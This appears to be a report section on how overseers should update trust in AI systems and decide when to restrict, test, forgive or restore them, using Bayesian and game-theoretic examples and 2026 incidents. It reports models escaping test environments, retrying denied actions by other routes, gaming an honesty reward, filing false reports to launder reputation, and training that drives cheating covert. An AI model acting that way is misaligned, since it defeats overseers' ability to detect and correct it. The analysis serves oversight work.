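| Share of departures that overseers detect | Chance that an untrustworthy system would look clean | Probability that the system is untrustworthy | Clean runs needed for the same reassurance as with full detection |
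|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 0.5% | 3,000 |
| 10% | 74% | 7.6% | 30,000 |
| 1% | 97% | 9.7% | 300,000 |

The same clean record reduces the probability that the system is untrustworthy from 10% to 0.5% with full detection, but hardly reduces it with 1% detection.

Concealment can also make a noticed departure count in an agent's favour. In the first example of Bayes' rule, an agent with bad objectives took an unauthorised action in one of every 1,000 runs, and a sound agent did so in one of every 10,000. If overseers noticed 90% of the sound agent's clumsy mistakes but only 5% of what the bad agent tried to hide, they would notice a departure about once in 11,000 runs of the sound agent and once in 20,000 runs of the bad one. Seeing a departure would then be slight evidence that the agent was sound. Overseers should not rely on this conclusion unless they have good reason to think that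 a bad agent would hide its actions that well.

Overseers can estimate their detection rate by having two teams search the same records independently. Suppose one team finds 20 departures, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's departures. If its 15 are also about half of all departures, there were about 30 in total, and the two teams together missed about five. This estimate is too low if both teams tend to miss the same departures, which is likely when a system has deliberately hidden them.

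## From belief to action: restricting, investigating and restoring trust

Two overseers who agree on how likely a system is to have bad objectives can still disagree about whether to restrict it, because the decision also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### When to restrict

Let $p$ be the probability that the system's objectives have changed for the worse or were bad all along. Let $R$ be the cost of needlessly restricting a sound system and $T$ the cost of trusting a bad one. Overseers who restrict the system expect to lose $(1-p)R$, and overseers who leave it alone expect to lose $pT$. Restricting is therefore better when

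$$pT > (1-p)R, \quad\text{which means}\quad p > \frac{R}{R+T}.$$

Suppose restricting a sound agent would cost a company 20, in thousands of dollars. The damage a bad agent could do depends on its job:

| Job | Cost of misplaced trust | Threshold | At 1% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting internal documents | 10 | 67% | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| Answering customers | 180 | 10% | Leave alone | Restrict |
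| Making payments | 20,000 | 0.1% | Restrict | Restrict |

In the earlier example of a system that may change unseen, a departure raised the probability of untrustworthiness from 1% to about 50%. This increase changes the decision only for the agent that answers customers. The payments agent was already too risky at 1%, so its overseers should have restricted it before anything went wrong. Even a long clean record could not have justified giving it that job without other safeguards, because the possibility of an unseen change kept the probability at 1% or higher.

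Estimates of the harm from misplaced trust should include harm to outsiders. If counting all the damage puts the threshold at 1%, a company that counts only a tenth of it, because other people would suffer the rest, will use a threshold of about 9%.

The rule covers only the danger from bad objectives. A system with good objectives may still make too many mistakes for a particular job, which is a separate reason to restrict it.

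### Pausing to test

Overseers can often avoid choosing between full trust and withdrawal by pausing the system while they test it. Suppose withdrawing a sound system costs 100 and trusting a bad one costs 1,000, so the threshold is about 9%. A short pause costs 5. During the pause, the overseers run a test that a bad system fails 95% of the time and a sound one 5% of the time, then withdraw the system if it fails and restore it if it passes. The expected costs are:

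| Probability of bad objectives | Trust at once | Withdraw at once | Pause and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 99 | 10.5 |
| 10% | 100 | 90 | 14.5 |
| 50% | 500 | 50 | 32.5 |

Testing helps most when the probability is near the threshold. At 1%, testing is no better than trusting the system immediately. At 95%, even a pass would only lower the probability to 50%, so the result could not change the decision.

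The test must also reliably distinguish a bad system from a good one. If a bad system recognised half of these tests and behaved well in them, a pass would lower the probability that the system is bad only from 50% to 36%. The overseers should then withdraw the system whatever the result, so the pause would gain them nothing.

Some restrictions cause so little disruption that overseers can impose them automatically. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring tools alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and pause the activity if the teams can't resolve the alert in that time.

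Restricting a model can also help overseers distinguish between explanations for its behavior. Claude Code has an automatic mode that denies dangerous actions but lets the agent continue. Anthropic applied it to the transcripts of the July break-ins and reran the models from some of the points where it would have intervened. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company after a denial, which fits the earlier finding that it had misunderstood what it was authorized to do. Mythos 5 often tried a similar action by another route, as one would expect from a model that persists until its task is finished. These were limited experiments, and the tool would have denied only 7% of the internal research model's actions, so overseers can't rely on denials to reveal every problem.

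### Forgiving mistakes

Game theorists have studied how to respond when a partner's bad act may have been an accident. They often use the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In a common version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Players who meet repeatedly can use tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move.

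If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the two then take turns retaliating until another accident interrupts the cycle. *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) showed that performance deteriorates drastically even when accidents are extremely rare. Some unconditional generosity repairs the damage without exposing the generous player to exploitation.

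The payoffs limit how generous a player can safely be. Suppose a player overlooks each defection with probability $g$. A partner who defects once and then goes back to cooperating gains 2 immediately, but loses 3 in the next round if the player retaliates. Defecting does not pay if

$$3(1-g) \ge 2, \quad\text{which means}\quad g \le \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

If both players overlook a third of defections, an accident leads to two retaliations on average instead of an endless series. *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, by Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, also found in experiments with people that accidents reduced cooperation with a strictly reciprocating partner and that generosity helped.

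If overseers withdrew every AI system that acted out of character once, they would eventually remove most of the good ones. A sound system that acts out of character by mistake in 0.1% of periods has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 periods. This is a bigger worry for overseers than an endless cycle of retaliation, because an AI system does not usually retaliate when they restrict it.

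The safe level of generosity in the prisoner's dilemma depends on every round having the same stakes. Overseers who forgave a third of all departures regardless of harm would give a patient system a good chance of escaping punishment for one disastrous act. They should forgive only small departures, and should still record the ones they forgive, since several small departures towards the same end may reveal an objective.

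Governments build some tolerance into their agreements too. Downs and Rocke, in *Optimal Imperfection*, argue that domestic uncertainty shapes international relations partly because governments design institutions knowing that errors are possible. They argue that penalties in trade agreements should be mild enough that a government under exceptional pressure at home can occasionally break a rule without destroying the agreement. Rosendorff and Milner, in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, similarly argue for escape clauses, which let a government openly and temporarily suspend an obligation. Governments should face some penalty for using the clause, so that they save it for real emergencies.

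The nearest equivalent for an AI agent is permission to give up on a task. Some of the models in the July incidents stopped, or tried to stop, when they had a way out. But if quitting is too easy, an agent may abandon work it could have finished. Anthropic saw weak evidence of this when it first trained models to accept that some tasks were impossible, and worried that the training had made them lazy. It now thinks the training was not a major cause.

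### Restoring freedom in steps

In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for hostile governments to rebuild trust gradually. One side announces a series of concessions and makes them on schedule, without first negotiating a bargain. Each concession is small enough that the other side can't do serious damage by exploiting it. If the other side responds in kind, the first side makes larger concessions. If the other side exploits them, the first side responds firmly but in proportion, and remains willing to try again.

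Overseers can restore an AI system's freedom in similar steps. Good behaviour under close supervision reveals little, so each step should give the system another opportunity like the one it took, while keeping the possible damage small.

In the earlier example of a system that waits for openings, the overseers still see a 54% probability that the system is untrustworthy after one departure and 50 clean periods under supervision. If they now reintroduce openings that an untrustworthy system would take in 10% of periods, about 46 more clean periods would bring that probability down to 1%. A patient system may still pass up these small openings, as Sobel's enemy does, so fully restoring trust always carries some risk.

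### Scores that agents can exploit

Overseers of many agents may want to automate decisions about trust. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tested several ways of doing this in simulations of social media marketing, competing chatbots and a shared fishery. They made half of the agents bad, either by training them on unrelated harmful material, such as insecure code, or by prompting them to win at all costs, sometimes with hints about abusing the rules. Agents could report each other for misconduct, and the platform could remove offenders.

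At first, the platform removed every agent that another agent reported. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, bad agents filed false reports against their competitors, even when nobody had trained or told them to. With these agents present, the platform removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones.

Ye and Steinhardt then gave each agent a score for the reliability of its reports, so that reports from unreliable agents counted for less. After $v$ valid reports and $f$ false ones, the score is

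$$\frac{2+v}{3+v+f}.$$

An agent that files one valid report for every two false ones can keep a score of about 1/3 indefinitely. The researchers call this *reputation laundering*. Multiplying the penalty for each false report by a constant $k$ lowers the score at which such an agent settles, but does not stop it from settling. They therefore also made each false report cost more than the one before:

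$$\frac{2+v}{3+v+k(1+2+\dots+f)}.$$

With $k=3$, the rules give these scores:

| Reports filed | Equal weights | Triple penalty | Escalating penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 valid, 20 false | 36% | 16% | 2% |
| 100 valid, 200 false | 34% | 15% | 0.2% |
| 95 valid, 5 false | 94% | 86% | 68% |
| 950 valid, 50 false | 95% | 86% | 20% |

The score with equal weights is a reasonable estimate of how often an agent's reports are right but a poor measure of honesty, because dishonest agents also file accurate reports when it suits them. In the fishery, where other agents' overfishing hurt everyone, most reports from bad agents trained on unrelated material were accurate.

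The escalating penalty was the most dependable rule, coming first or second in 11 of 12 combinations of simulation and type of bad agent. A harsher rule removed any agent whose report an automated checker rejected. It did best in several combinations but worse than chance in one, and it treated an honest mistake as severely as deliberate abuse.

In the last row of the table, an honest agent whose reports are wrong 5% of the time has lost most of its standing after 1,000 reports, because its old mistakes never expire and each new one carries a larger penalty. This suggests a problem that simulations of only 15 rounds would hardly reveal. Overseers who use escalating penalties over long periods should let old mistakes expire. They would also need to test the rule on other conduct, since these scores measured only how reliably agents reported each other.

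### When the system can anticipate the response

A rule for responding to departures can change how often they happen, if the system knows or guesses the rule. Dafoe, Zwetsloot and Cebul (2021), in *Reputations for Resolve and Higher-Order Beliefs in Crisis Bargaining*, studied a similar effect between governments. A government that stands firm changes its rival's opinion of it. The government may also come to believe that the rival now expects it to stand firm, which makes standing firm more attractive. In their survey experiment, such beliefs about others' beliefs, called *higher-order beliefs*, accounted for 40% to 70% of the effect of reputation.

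An AI system might learn its overseers' rule from published policies, its instructions or its own notes. In the earlier notation, a misaligned system commits a forbidden act when its gain $G$ exceeds $qV$, the chance of getting caught multiplied by the value of continued trust. If overseers always forgive a first departure, the system loses nothing by getting caught once, so it can save that departure for the best opportunity. If they never forgive, a system that has already lost their trust has no trust left to lose, so any gain is enough reason to commit a forbidden act. A system whose mistake hasn't been detected also has a strong reason to hide it. A response that grows with the harm done, and is milder when the system reports its own mistake, avoids the worst effects of both rules.

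Governments can also hide their intentions because they expect a rival to react to them. In most models of signalling, an irresolute state wants to look resolute. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2024) describes the opposite case, in which a resolute state acts irresolute because it expects its rival to prepare for war if it reveals its resolve. It hopes to catch the rival unprepared, even though the rival would sometimes have given way had it known. An AI system that expects its overseers to tighten security at the first sign of bad objectives has a similar reason to look harmless.

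Training can produce concealment even in a system that does not anticipate anything. Suppose a model cheats openly in 8% of tasks and covertly in 2%, and a monitor catches 90% of the open cheating but only 10% of the covert cheating. If each round of training reduces each kind of cheating by the share the monitor catches, then after two rounds the model cheats openly in 0.08% of tasks and covertly in 1.62%. Detected cheating has fallen by 97%, but total cheating has fallen by 83%, and 95% of what remains is covert.

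Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes several attempts to avoid this problem. In February 2026, while training Claude Mythos Preview, the company noticed that the model was writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. It discarded three days of training, changed the training environments and resumed from a version that had not learned the habit, rather than simply penalising the notes. It also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its real thinking, and introduced technical measures to make this less likely.

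### What Anthropic did after the incidents

After the July incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests. It built a monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks and added a similar monitor to them, modified so that training would not reward models for evading it. By the end of August, most of this training had resumed, but some environments remained paused pending a manual review or a newer version of the monitor.

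Outside testers of unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now isolate their test environments and check that the tasks are solvable. They must also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that the model has no access may be false.

*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in October, Anthropic disclosed the false police tip and other unintended actions on real websites, and suspended live web access in all of its internal evaluations. The tip came before the August measures, so it does not show that they failed. The suspension does not cover internal use, presumably because employees need Claude to use the web for their work, so restricting it there would be more disruptive.

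The threshold rule helps explain why Anthropic tightened its restrictions even though it did not think it had found a new kind of misalignment. Its April 2026 risk report had already described Mythos Preview as willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, but Anthropic did not believe the model had dangerous coherent goals. In September, the company wrote that the incidents had changed its view of how severe the consequences of these known failings could be. A higher estimate of the damage lowers the threshold for restriction, even if the estimated probability of bad objectives stays the same.

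Some of Anthropic's measures make sense only if the models' objectives were partly at fault, while others would be right whatever the cause:

| Measure | Does it depend on a belief about objectives? |
|---|---|
| Isolating test environments and suspending live web access | No, because a random error or a misreading can also harm outsiders |
| Blocking escape attempts as they happen | No, for the same reason |
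| Checking that tasks are solvable and stating limits as instructions | No, though this helps most against misreadings |
| Pausing higher-risk training | Partly, because the case is strongest if training was creating bad tendencies |
| Rewarding models for stopping when a task is impossible | Yes, because it targets the tendency to finish at any cost |

Anthropic's edited reruns, and the independent review it has commissioned from METR, help to decide whether the measures that depend on objectives are worthwhile.

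Overseers can immediately take measures that work regardless of a system's objectives, such as sealing its environment, before they know why it acted out of character. But sealing the environment does not change those objectives. If Anthropic had kept to its July explanation, that the incidents were mainly operational failures, it could have sealed the environments and seen no further break-ins, while its next models still had the tendency that led to the incidents.

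Anthropic and OpenAI are responding to their incidents by slowing or pausing some training and releases, and by giving some models to selected partners first, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Neither has stopped development altogether. Such partial restrictions can be sensible under the threshold rule, because they reduce the damage a bad system could do without giving up all the benefits of a sound one. They also have to keep pace with the models' capabilities, since a more capable system could do more damage with the same freedom.
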